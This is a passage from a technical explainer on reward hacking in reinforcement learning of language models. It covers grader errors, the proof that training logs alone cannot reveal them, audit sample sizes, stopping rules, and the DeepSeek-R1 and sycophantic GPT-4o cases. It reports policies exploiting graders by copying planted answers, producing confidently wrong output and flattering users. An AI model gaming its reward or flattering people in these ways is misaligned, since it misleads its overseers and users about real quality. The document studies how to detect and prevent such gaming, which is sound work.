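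Researchers agree more on how to read the scores. A random reward can't teach a model which answers are right, so the gains must come from what the model already had, whether habits, dormant skills or memorized problems. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues themselves say that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect genuine improvements in capability. *Checking the Checkers* adds that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful.

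A control run with random rewards shows how much of a gain does not depend on the grader, although it takes as much compute as the main run. In the calibrated-grader experiment described earlier, the policy trained on random rewards barely improved, so most of the gain depended on the grader.

### Checks, from cheapest to most expensive

The first check is to generate answers to a few hundred training prompts with the evaluation's template, sampling settings and length limit, then score them with the training grader. The average should match the reward in the training log for the same checkpoint, apart from sampling noise. The policy, prompts and grader are the same, so neither exploitation nor a harder test can explain a difference. The developer can then locate the fault by changing one setting at a time. Running this check on the starting model catches a formatting mismatch before training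 begins.

The formula that turns verdicts into a score needs the same comparison. For the legal and financial questions, Plesner and colleagues trained on one formula and plotted results with another. Suppose a rubric offers 30 points and has up to 10 points in penalties, and an answer earns 12 points with no penalties. The plotted score is 12/30, or 0.40. The training reward adds the 10 possible penalty points to the numerator and denominator, which gives 22/40, or 0.55. Plotting both scores on one chart would show a gap of 0.15 caused entirely by the difference in formulas. The researchers label the two scores and avoid mixing them in their charts.

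Rescoring old checkpoints takes somewhat more work, because the developer has to rerun the whole test on the starting model and the best earlier checkpoint. If an old checkpoint no longer gets the same score, the evaluation has probably changed, perhaps through a new version of the judge. When results won't reproduce, Verma suggests first checking the sample size, the sampling settings and the answer extractor. One of Verma's own rankings, based on 36 test samples, changed when the test grew to 500.

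The next step is to test the model on new problems, since rescoring can't reveal that the model saw the test in pretraining. The developer can quickly check whether new problems are needed by showing the model part of each old one, as Wu and colleagues did. A program can generate any number of arithmetic problems with known answers, but in most subjects people have to write and check the problems. New problems may be harder than the old ones, so the developer should compare how much the score changed from the starting model to the trained one on each set, not the scores themselves.

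Reading the answers takes the most human time, because the reader has to know the subject. The most informative cases are problems that an earlier checkpoint got right and the current one gets wrong. A solution that stops mid-sentence suggests a problem with the length limit, a correct result in unexpected notation suggests a problem with the extractor, and recited search results suggest a missing mask. If the answers are complete and readable but have become worse in ways the grader rewards, the policy is probably exploiting the grader.

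## What a training log cannot show without outside checks

The AI agent that dated six planted exploits from a training log had no reference scores, but it knew what a normal answer looks like. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that without such outside knowledge, no analysis of a training log can reliably show whether the grader is accepting wrong answers. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check decides each reward.

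### More reward, fewer correct answers

Moya and colleagues model a fixed grader that accepts or rejects each answer. They assume that it accepts every correct answer, so every rejected answer is wrong. An accepted answer is either correct or an accepted error, such as a program that passes the available tests but fails on other inputs.

Two numbers describe the policy at any step: the acceptance rate p, which is the share of all answers that the grader accepts, and q, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. An accepted answer earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0, so p is also the average learned reward. The true score is p(1 − q), the share of all answers that are correct, and the gap between learned reward and true score is pq.

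Suppose the share of answers accepted, p, rises from 0.5 to 0.8 during training, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong, q, rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The true score drops from 0.45 to 0.40, and accepted errors grow from 0.05 to 0.40 of all answers. The log contains only p, so it shows an improvement of 0.3.

The true score is falling whenever

p × (growth of q) > (1 − q) × (growth of p)

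The left side is the loss from a larger share of errors among the accepted answers, and the right side is the gain in correct answers from a higher acceptance rate. Suppose p is 0.6, q is 0.3, and p grows by 0.01 per step, which adds 0.007 to the true score. If q grows by 0.02 per step, the loss is 0.012 and the true score falls. If q grows by only 0.01, the loss is 0.006 and the true score still rises slightly, even though a growing share of the accepted answers are wrong.

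Moya and colleagues identify two forces that determine whether q grows. One, which they call hack bias, arises because accepted errors earn the same reward as correct answers, so they influence each update in proportion to their share, q. Hack bias never pushes q down, and other things being equal, it gets stronger as q rises.

The other force is leakage, which depends on how the three kinds of answer resemble one another. Suppose rejected answers sound hesitant, correct ones sound fairly confident and accepted errors sound the most confident. Training moves the policy away from hesitant answers and toward confident ones, which makes accepted errors more common relative to correct answers. If accepted errors resemble rejected answers instead, training away from the rejected answers makes the errors rarer relative to correct answers. Leakage then opposes hack bias and can outweigh it.

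The researchers tested this in a simulation where a small policy chose among 48 possible answers to each of eight prompts. The grader accepted two-thirds of the answers at the start. The true score fell throughout when half of the accepted answers were wrong, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and rose throughout when 10% were wrong. But with q at 30%, changing only the features of the rejected answers could make the true score fall almost from the beginning or rise throughout. A developer who knew p and q exactly at the start therefore could not have predicted the course of the run from them.

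### Two worlds with the same log

In the impossibility proof, the log is as complete as possible, with every prompt, answer and verdict, along with the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients. Suppose two worlds have the same starting policy, grader and random numbers, but every accepted answer is correct in world A, while some are wrong in world B.

At the first step, the policy writes the same answers in both worlds, the grader gives the same verdicts, and the algorithm makes the same update. The policies are therefore identical at the second step, and so on to the end of the run. None of these calculations uses correctness, so the two logs are the same. A monitor that uses only the log must raise an alarm in both worlds or in neither. If it makes random choices, its detection rate in world B equals its false-alarm rate in world A. Training for longer doesn't help, because the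 logs stay identical.

Even if we know that some accepted answers are wrong, the log can't show us which ones. Suppose world C is the same as world B, except that the correct accepted answers are wrong and the wrong ones are correct. Worlds B and C also produce identical logs. Any guess about whether a particular accepted answer is correct will be right in one world and wrong in the other, so no monitor can guarantee better than even odds.

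The same swap shows that no remedy based on the log alone is guaranteed to work. An update that makes accepted errors rarer in world B makes correct answers rarer in world C. This is also true of a KL penalty. Keeping the policy within K nats of the starting model limits the change in the share of accepted errors to √(K/2), but doesn't determine whether the share rises or falls. At 0.02 nats, the share can move by at most 10 percentage points. From 2 nats upwards, the bound is at least 100 points, so it no longer restricts the change.

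Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues made a similar argument in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). Their example is a household robot that receives maximum reward in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. The robot's rewards alone can't rule out the possibility that the shower reward is genuine and the reward for baking cakes comes from the fault. Everitt and colleagues call their result "not surprising", because allowing every possible fault removes any connection between observed and true reward.

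### What a reader brings to the log

Moya and colleagues' proof similarly allows any assignment of correctness in which the rejected answers are wrong, including one in which an accepted "2 + 2 = 5" is correct. Anyone who knows arithmetic can rule out that assignment by reading the answer. The researchers acknowledge that a monitor may succeed on a particular task, and that knowledge of the task can remove the ambiguity. A monitor is therefore only as reliable as the knowledge or assumptions it uses to judge what is correct.

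*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a detection method called GRIFT, which computes how training on each answer would change the policy, compresses the result into a short list of numbers, and sorts the answers into two clusters. These steps need no information about correctness, but they don't show which cluster contains the exploits. To find out, a reader has to examine 16 answers from each cluster, a task given to a language model in the experiments. GRIFT reached an F1 score of about 80% on coding problems and on logic questions from a law-school admission test. It worked less well on mathematics problems once more than 90% of the answers were exploits, because the clustering favours groups of similar size.

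Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, look for exploits without relying on someone to read the policy's outputs. They assume that exploiting a loophole takes less reasoning than solving the problem, so they cut the policy's reasoning short at several points, force it to answer, and measure how early the answer earns the reward. In one experiment, they put the correct answer in the prompt, disguised as a problem number. As the policy learned to copy it, forced early answers earned more and more reward, which did not happen for a policy trained without the loophole. KL divergence and reasoning length changed in much the same way in both runs, so neither would have revealed the exploit.

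The alarm threshold in this method comes from the starting model, which the researchers assume does not exploit anything. The method could therefore miss an exploit that the starting model already uses, or one that takes as much reasoning as an honest solution.

Additional graders can also supply outside information, but only if their errors are limited. Everitt and colleagues prove that one source of feedback known to be reliable is enough. Without one, if up to k sources may be wrong, more than 2k must report on the same thing for the majority to be right. Three graders would be enough if at most one of them were wrong about any answer. Language-model judges may not meet this condition, because they often make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that nine leading judges together are equivalent to only about two independent votes.

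Finding some software faults also requires comparing the code or results with something outside the run. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a one-line error in TRL, a widely used open-source training library, that made the updates wrong. The training loss fell normally and the policy seemed to improve. A contributor found the error by comparing the code with a published specification of the algorithm.

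### What audits add

In an audit, someone checks whether an accepted answer is correct. Each audit rules out every world inconsistent with its result. Moya and colleagues tested whether a limited number of audits could also repair training.

Researchers gave Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, six digits and a table showing which two digits should replace each one. The correct answer has 12 digits, but the grader checked only the last two. Every prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and the right last two digits, so the model could earn the reward by copying it. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers. Over the next 20 rounds of ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of answers to test prompts that the grader accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

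In other runs from the same starting model, audits revealed which accepted answers were wrong. The researchers adjusted each update to make those answers less likely while trying to leave the growth in acceptance unchanged. Averaged over five runs, the final policy was correct 97.2% of the time when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter, which took about 72 audits per run instead of 293. A simpler correction that didn't try to preserve the growth in acceptance improved more slowly at first but ended at 98.4% and 96.1%, respectively. The audit labels therefore seem to matter more than the exact form of the correction.

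This was an easy case for audits. A program supplied error-free labels, and 56% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, so even a few audits found plenty of errors to correct. If only 1% had been wrong, 72 audits would have found fewer than one error on average.

### How many answers to audit

Audits can also serve simply to measure q. If a share w of accepted answers is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen ones are all correct is (1 − w)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on w, with 95% confidence:

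w = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* derives this formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. For more than about 30 answers, 3/n approximates it well. The table also gives the limit when the audit finds one error.

| Accepted answers audited | Upper limit on q, no errors found | Upper limit on q, one error found |
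|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

If an audit of 300 answers finds no errors, we can estimate that q is below about 1%. With a logged acceptance rate of 0.80, the true score is then at least about 0.79.

That calculation uses only accepted answers because the model assumes that the grader never rejects a correct one, but many real graders do. According to *Checking the Checkers*, programs that compare final answers in mathematics rarely accept a wrong answer but reject 7% to 14% of correct ones on average. With such a grader, p(1 − q) understates the true score, and the developer should also audit some rejected answers. Dropping the assumption does not make the log sufficient on its own, since it only adds more situations that could have produced the same log.

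The limits also assume that the auditor recognizes every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thorough the search was before interpreting a result of zero. If an auditor notices only half of the errors, finding no errors in 300 answers puts q below about 2%, not 1%. An error that the auditor always misses could be in any number of answers.

Auditing one answer to each of 300 problems is better than auditing eight answers to each of 38, because a grader that makes a mistake on one answer often makes it on other answers to the same problem. *Checking the Checkers* reports a correlation of 0.53 between grader failures within groups of eight answers. At that correlation, the 304 grouped answers give about as much information as 65 independent ones, and the upper limit on the grader's error rate after an audit that finds no errors rises to nearly 5%.

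*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) includes a real audit of this kind. The grader was a set of programs, written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, that checked counterexamples to mathematical statements. One of the researchers examined 101 accepted answers, two of which were wrong, and 76 rejected answers, two of which were correct. The researchers found no evidence of exploitation. The measured q is 2.0%, but with only 101 accepted answers, the upper limit is about 6%. The sample also combined several training configurations, so a higher rate in one of them could have gone unnoticed.

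### Why one audit is not enough

A clean audit at step 100 is weak evidence about step 200, even if the grader's error rate stays the same. Suppose the grader accepts all correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the policy is right half the time, 9% of accepted answers are wrong. On harder problems, where the policy is right only 10% of the time, 47% are wrong. A change in the training problems can therefore raise this share, q, even if the policy isn't exploiting the grader.

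The grader may also catch fewer errors as the policy improves. *Checking the Checkers* cites one grader that rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. This compares two models rather than steps of one training run, so it doesn't show how quickly the rejection rate would fall during training.

Moya and colleagues warn that corrections based on old audits can weaken, or even push in the wrong direction, as the policy changes. An estimate of the correction is unbiased only if every accepted answer from the current policy has a known, nonzero chance of being audited. If auditors always skip very long answers, for example, the estimate is not guaranteed to account for errors in those answers.

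How often to repeat the audit depends on how fast an exploit can spread. In Prime Intellect's word experiment, the odds of the two most common rewarded words grew by about 25% per step. A clean audit of 300 answers can barely rule out an exploit present in 1% of answers, and at that growth rate such an exploit would reach half of them about 21 steps later. Slower growth leaves more time but is harder to confirm. If q rises from 5% to 10% between two checkpoints, auditing 300 answers at each will show a statistically significant increase only about two times out of three.

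## Rules for stopping early, and how they were tested

A stopping rule determines during a run whether training should continue. Some rules need held-out scores at regular intervals. Others use only the learned reward or the KL divergence, but the developer has to know more in advance, such as how far the grader's score can differ from the true score.

### Why the true reward turns

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied decision problems with a limited number of states and actions. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to a fixed direction in the space of frequencies. The possible policies fill a region of that space with flat walls.

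In an invented example, a policy meets two situations equally often and has two options in each. It takes the first option with probability x in one situation and y in the other, so the possible policies form a square. The learned reward is 2x + y and the true reward is 2x − y. A policy that starts by choosing at random gains learned reward fastest by raising x twice as fast as y.

| | x | y | Learned reward | True reward |
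|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| x reaches its limit | 1 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| End of training | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

While the probabilities x and y can both grow, the benefit of a higher x outweighs the harm of a higher y. Once x reaches 1, the policy can gain learned reward only by raising y, which lowers the true reward. This happens because the policy has no changes left that would raise both rewards, even though the grader is no worse than before.

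### Stopping when the angle is known

The angle between the two directions measures how much the rewards differ. At 0 degrees they rank all policies identically, and in the example the angle is 53 degrees. Karwowski and colleagues prove that training is safe as long as

gain in learned reward per unit of distance ≥ sin(θ) × the steepest possible gain

where θ is the largest angle the developer considers possible and distance means the change in the action frequencies. In the example, the policy gains 2.24 per unit of distance at first, which is the steepest possible rate. Along the wall it gains only 1, or 45% of that. The sine of 53 degrees is 0.8, so the rule stops training at the wall, where the true reward peaks.

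The rule doesn't use the true reward, so it has to stop training before any reward function within angle θ of the learned one would fall. If the true reward were x + y, which is 18 degrees from the learned one, it would have risen from 1.75 to 2 along the wall. A developer who knew only that the angle was at most 53 degrees would have stopped early and missed that gain. But θ can also be too small. With any θ below about 27 degrees, the rule allows training to the end, and a true reward of 2x − y then falls by the full amount.

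The researchers tested about 30,000 combinations of environment, learned reward and true reward in small mazes, trees and random problems with up to 512 states. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of these combinations. That share depends on how they made the learned rewards, which were blends of the true reward and a random one. When the stopping rule was given the actual angle, it prevented every fall.

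Karwowski and colleagues found that stopping this cautiously lost, on average, 10% of the true reward in random problems, about 20% in trees, about 30% in simple mazes and 44% in mazes with a cliff. The median loss in random problems was only about 0.1%, so a minority of runs there accounted for most of the loss. Even among runs whose true reward would have fallen, stopping often lost more reward than it saved. The researchers' fitted line implies that stopping produced a net gain on average only when the fall exceeded about a fifth of the range between the worst and best policies, though individual results varied widely.

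Nobody can apply this rule directly to a language model. A state would be all the text so far, so there are far too many frequencies to compute exactly, and estimating them from samples would take a lot of computation and give noisy results. The angle is also hard to bound because, unlike the correlation that Laidlaw and colleagues use, it covers behaviour the starting policy never shows. Karwowski and colleagues also suggest pausing at the stopping point to collect more information about the true reward, then continuing. They prove that this leads to the best policy if each round of information shrinks the possible angle towards zero.

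### Stopping after two drops

A developer with held-out scores can decide when to stop without knowing the angle. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for companies that run many customers' training jobs on shared computers. After each evaluation, the software compares the held-out score with the previous one. After two drops in a row, it ends the run, keeps the best checkpoint and frees the processors for other jobs.

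The simulation used to test the rule had 200 jobs, 80% of them reinforcement learning. In about 60% of the reinforcement-learning runs, the held-out score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the rest, it rose until the end, apart from random noise. The software evaluated each run after every 15% of its planned length.

| Rule | Bad runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped | Share of stopped runs that were bad |
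|---|---|---|---|
| Two successive drops in held-out score | 99.3% | 1.5% | 98.3% |
| Fixed point (50% or 65% of planned length) | 100% | 64.5% | 57.1% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% | 57.0% |

The fixed-point rule stopped every reinforcement-learning run, healthy or not. Its false-alarm rate is 64.5% rather than 100%, evidently because the healthy runs counted include other kinds of fine-tuning, which the rule does not stop. Among reinforcement-learning runs alone, the two-drop rule's false-alarm rate rises to about 2%, and the loss rule stops healthy runs about as often as bad ones, so training loss did not help distinguish them.

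The simulation favours the two-drop rule because its healthy runs keep improving. Real scores often level off, as the panel's score did in the medical run with the weak grader, but the simulation included no reinforcement-learning runs that level off. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing test is a replay on real training logs. They did test the rule at different noise levels. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 on a score from 0 to 1, the rule caught 88.9% of bad runs and stopped 7.2% of healthy ones. At 0.12, it caught 69.6% of bad runs and stopped 14.0% of healthy ones.

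### How often chance produces two drops

Suppose the true score is flat and each measured score has independent noise. Three successive scores can fall in six possible orders, all equally likely, and in one of them each score is lower than the one before. The chance of two successive drops is therefore 1/6 for any three evaluations. Over a whole run the chances accumulate:

| Evaluations in a flat run | Chance that the two-drop rule fires |
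|---|---|
| 3 | 17% |
| 6 | 52% |
| 10 | 77% |
| 20 | 97% |

A larger test doesn't help. The rule uses only the order of the scores, and on a flat curve that order is random however small the noise is (unless scores tie). The problem can be worse if errors carry over from one checkpoint to the next. If scores follow a random walk, the chance that any three evaluations trigger the rule is 1/4.

False alarms are much less likely when the curve is rising. If the true score rises between evaluations by one standard deviation of the noise, the chance that any given three evaluations trigger a false alarm falls from 17% to about 1.6%. This explains most of the difference between the simulated false-alarm rate and the 52% expected for a flat run with six evaluations.

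Stopping a flat run saves computing time and loses nothing if the score would have stayed flat. But some plateaus are temporary, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the policy was exploiting its grader. Evaluating more often makes false alarms more likely. Zhang and colleagues found that evaluating every 5% of a run instead of every 15% raised the computing time saved from 9.9% to 24.1% of the planned total. They give no false-alarm rate for the shorter interval, at which a flat run would have about 20 evaluations.

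One remedy is to require a minimum size for each of the two drops. If the minimum is one standard deviation of the noise, any three consecutive scores on a flat curve have about a 1.6% chance of triggering the rule, and the chance over ten evaluations is at most 13%. A larger test now helps, because less noise allows a smaller minimum. But the rule becomes slower to detect gradual damage. If the true score falls by half a standard deviation per evaluation, any three consecutive scores trigger the rule only about 6% of the time.

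Gradual damage is easier to detect when the current checkpoint is compared with the best earlier one instead of the previous one, because the losses add up. In the first section's example of 500 problems, the difference between two checkpoints tested on the same problems had a standard error of 2.2 points. If a policy loses one point per evaluation, each drop is too small to distinguish from noise, but after five evaluations the policy is 5 points, or 2.3 standard errors, below its best.

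The best earlier score is partly luck, so even an equally good checkpoint will usually score lower. To avoid this bias, a developer can respond to two drops by scoring the current and best earlier checkpoints on the same set of new problems, and stop training only if the current one is worse by about two standard errors. On a flat curve, ten evaluations would trigger 1.3 of these checks on average, and each check would wrongly end the run about 2.5% of the time. This would cut the false-alarm rate from 77% to about 3%.

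None of these versions can detect damage that the held-out score doesn't measure. In the medical run with the strong grader, the HealthBench score improved while judges without the rubric came to prefer the starting model.

### Waiting for the learned reward to flatten

Held-out scores take a lot of resources to collect, so developers look for signs of when to stop in the learned-reward curve they already have. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) trained policies by repeatedly generating several answers per prompt and fine-tuning on the one the reward model scored highest. In an appendix, they optimized against two small reward models, with 124 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and used a 3-billion-parameter model as the gold model. The gold score typically fell once the learned reward had leveled off or slowed sharply. They saw the same pattern with ordinary reinforcement learning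 and recommend stopping early.

The geometry above gives a reason to expect this. When the policy reaches a boundary, the learned reward rises more slowly, and further gains in it are less likely to come with gains in the true reward. But the rule from that analysis measures gain per unit of distance, whereas a training chart usually shows gain per step. A lower learning rate therefore flattens the chart even if the policy is still moving in a good direction.

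A plateau in the learned reward was an unreliable stopping signal in other runs. In both weak-grader runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, the panel's score peaked around the middle of training, while the learned reward climbed almost to the last checkpoint. A developer waiting for the learned reward to flatten would have stopped far too late. With the access-control grader that checked only the decision, the learned reward was flat before the policy had learned anything. Dong and colleagues had only two graders and one gold model, so their observation is a reason to look more closely at a plateau, but it is not a tested rule.

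### Limiting the distance

A KL limit ends the run when the policy has moved a set distance from the starting model. A KL penalty had much the same effect in Gao and colleagues' simulation. The limit needs no scores during the run, but the developer has to know the distance at which the true score peaks, which varies widely. In a small dialogue experiment by Moskovitz and colleagues, described below, the evaluation score peaked and fell before the KL divergence reached 2. In the first round of Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the gold score stayed above zero until about 200 nats. The two studies may not calculate KL in the same way, but a limit taken from one would clearly be useless in the other.

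Wang and colleagues write in their survey of reward hacking that aggressive optimization inevitably harms true quality at high KL. That is too strong for a grader with only independent, light-tailed errors, where limiting KL would sacrifice real gains. With heavy-tailed errors, even a tight KL limit may not prevent exploitation. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) also notes this danger for KL penalties.

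Limiting how unusual answers become may work better than limiting the policy's overall distance from its starting point. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* used its measure of how unusual an answer's representation is to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter model. On two data sets, GPT-4 rated the stopped policy above both a policy trained to the end with the same kind of reward model and one trained with a KL penalty. The self-internalization gap is another possible stopping signal, but it works only with rubrics.

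### A ceiling on the learned reward

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) set a ceiling on the learned reward itself. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write the next line of a conversation. One reward measured word overlap with the real reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other measures of text quality and diversity as the reference score.

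Training on either reward alone made the reference score rise and then fall. Each reward's value at that peak became its ceiling. In a new run, the algorithm kept the policy as close as possible to the starting model while bringing both rewards to their ceilings. During training, it increased a reward's weight when that reward was below its ceiling and decreased the weight when the reward was above it. The weight could become negative, so that the policy gained by bringing the reward back down.

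This approach ended with a higher reference score than ordinary training and stayed more stable when training ran three times as long. A ceiling can therefore hold the rewards steady without ending the run, but it has to be accurate. Policies with ceilings 10% too low improved faster at first, then levelled off at a lower score. Ceilings 10% too high also gave worse results, because the policy kept raising both rewards after they had stopped being useful.

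The two rewards also interact. Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a surface to the reference scores over both rewards, and its highest point did not match the peaks found for each reward separately. Ceilings from this joint fit produced better policies. A developer who adds or replaces one reward model would therefore have to find all the ceilings again.

Ceilings remove the need for reference scores in the final run, but setting them requires reference scores from earlier runs. The researchers used ten runs to find theirs. They also tested a version that searches for the ceilings within a single run, but it has to query the reference score repeatedly. They used the same reference score to set the ceilings and evaluate the results, so the study doesn't show whether people would prefer the resulting text. The experiments also used a very small model and simple rewards. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization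 in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later applied the method to a reward model based on a language model. It repeated the search several times against a gold model and kept the most conservative ceiling, which is sensible when the peak varies between runs.

A ceiling on learned reward may not carry over to a run with different settings. In the simulation by Gao and colleagues, policies trained with a KL penalty earned more learned reward at the same distance from the initial policy, but their gold scores were no higher. A ceiling found without the penalty would therefore stop such a run before its gold score peaked. A policy can also reach the same learned reward by doing better work or by exploiting the grader, and the ceiling would stop training in either case.

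A gentler alternative is to make each additional point of learned reward count for less. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* replaces the reward with the Bradley–Terry probability that the answer beats a reference answer. A lead of 2 points over the reference then gives a reward of 0.88 and a lead of 4 gives 0.98, so the second two points add only 0.10. This method needs no reference scores, but it weakens the incentives to really improve and to exploit the learned reward equally.

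### Choosing a checkpoint afterwards

Stopping a run and choosing a checkpoint are separate decisions. A developer who stops too late wastes computing time but can still go back to an earlier checkpoint if it was kept, whereas stopping too early rules out later checkpoints that might have been better. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, about a third of the computing time without a stopping rule was used after a run had peaked. If that much extra computing time is acceptable, it is safer to let the run continue and choose a checkpoint later, when the scores before and after each one can be compared.

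Choosing a checkpoint by a fixed rule still requires a suitable score. *PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand implied meaning, chooses the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on a separate set of questions. The fixed rule prevents hand-picking, and the set shares no questions with the training data or the final tests. But the judge that scores the answers also supplies the training reward. If a policy learns to exploit that judge on new questions too, the rule will favour the checkpoint that exploits it most.

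Even with a good judge, the best of many noisy scores is usually too high, an effect that statisticians call the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for candidates whose true quality and measurement errors are both normally distributed and independent:

average overstatement = κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

Here e is the standard deviation of the noise, s is the standard deviation of the true scores, and κ is the average highest value among K draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.0 for K = 4, 1.5 for 10 and 1.9 for 20. With 20 equally good checkpoints and e = 2 points, the best measured score overstates the true score by about 3.7 points on average. If s is also 2 points, the overstatement is about 2.6 points. The formula is only approximate for a training run, because neighbouring checkpoints resemble each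 other more than random candidates do.

This bias can create an apparent decline. The run in the first case is flat, yet its last checkpoint will on average score 3.7 points below its best. Someone who measures the fall from the curve's highest point could easily mistake this for overoptimization.

Small test sets make the problem severe. Hu and Tang studied systems in which a model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions and keeps each new version that scores better. When these systems reused the same 16 test items throughout, their final scores were 13 to 20 points higher than their accuracy on separate items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. *TrialJev* (2026), which trains models to match patients to clinical trials, describes the checkpoint with the lowest development loss as a noisy choice. In one run, the loss on 15 development patients swung between 0.54 and 1.04 from checkpoint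 to checkpoint.

In *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues measured the bias on public leaderboards by ranking models on half of the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the leader's first score was off by an average of 2.38 points, and a statistical correction reduced this to 0.73. In their model, the bias among equally good candidates is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving the bias takes four times as many tasks.

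The winner's curse distorts the reported score more than it harms the choice of checkpoint. Gao and colleagues' curve is so flat near its peak that picking the wrong checkpoint there barely lowers the true score. To measure how good the chosen checkpoint is, a developer should score it and the starting model again on problems not used to make the choice. Hu and Tang found that using 64 such problems removed the average bias from the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

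## What the makers of released models saw and decided

Most of the stopping rules above come from simulations or small experiments. Three developers have described how they dealt with the same problem in models they released.

### DeepSeek-R1: 400 steps with a preference reward

DeepSeek describes how it trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in a technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and in a *Nature* article by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. For mathematics, programming and logic, it used rule-based rewards, with a program checking each answer. DeepSeek chose not to use learned reward models in these subjects because it had seen policies exploit them in large training runs, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power.

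Everyday requests have no answer key, so DeepSeek trained a helpfulness reward model for them on 66,000 pairs of answers. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair four times with the answers in random order, and the developers kept only pairs where the average verdict clearly favored one answer. They also matched the lengths of preferred and rejected answers across the data set so that the reward model would not learn to favor long answers.

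Despite this care, *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the policy exploited the reward model. A chart in the paper shows the reward rising during training while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, falls.

The final training stage of the released model lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400. DeepSeek said it did this because more steps with such a reward may lead to reward hacking. By contrast, it trained a related model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps on rule-based rewards alone.

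As described, this stopping rule sets a fixed limit on how many updates the policy makes against a grader that the developers know it can exploit. The rule needs no held-out score during the run, but a number of steps that is safe for one reward model and learning rate may be far too many for another. In the experiments with planted bonuses, exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478.

The chart's two curves also measure different tasks, which weakens it as evidence of exploitation. The reward model learned from non-reasoning questions, while Codeforces tests programming. Training on non-reasoning questions could make a policy worse at programming even if the reward model were perfect. To distinguish the two causes, the developers would need a second judge, preferably human, to rate the same answers the reward model scored. If those ratings rose too, the loss in programming would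 be a side effect of training on other tasks, and adding more programming problems might fix it. If they fell, the reward model would be at fault. Either result would be a reason to stop, so the chart was still a useful warning.

Scores from before and after the final stage suggest that DeepSeek stopped early enough to avoid serious damage. Guo and colleagues report that the model's Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029 and its score on AIME 2024 from 78.1% to 79.8%. But these figures cover all 1,700 steps, so the scores could have risen in the first 1,300 and fallen somewhat in the last 400.

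The largest improvements were on benchmarks of user preference, such as Arena-Hard, where the score rose from 75.6 to 92.3. This gain is less independent of the training reward than it looks, because DeepSeek-V3 had judged the reward model's training pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format. The benchmark's judge was a different model, GPT-4 Turbo, but the two may well rate responses similarly.

Human votes provide a better check. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between answers from two anonymous models, DeepSeek-R1 tied for first place in late January 2025 in a ranking adjusted for length and formatting. This shows that people liked the released model, but not whether 200 or 800 steps would have produced a better one.

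### GPT-4o: good measurements, bad update

DeepSeek-R1's developers were alerted to a problem when a second measurement fell. The main measurements for the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 looked good and did not reveal the fault. OpenAI explained the failure in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then in a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

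An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer earns 0.8 from the primary reward and 0.4 from user feedback, while a flattering answer earns 0.6 and 0.7. With the primary reward alone, the candid answer scores higher. Suppose two separate changes then each shift a quarter of the total weight to user feedback. Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead, 0.70 to 0.625, but both together put the flattering answer ahead, 0.65 to 0.60. Testing the changes one at a time would not reveal the problem.

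Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's general behavior:

- Offline evaluations, which covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, generally looked good.
- In small A/B tests, which gave the new model to a limited number of users, people seemed to like it.
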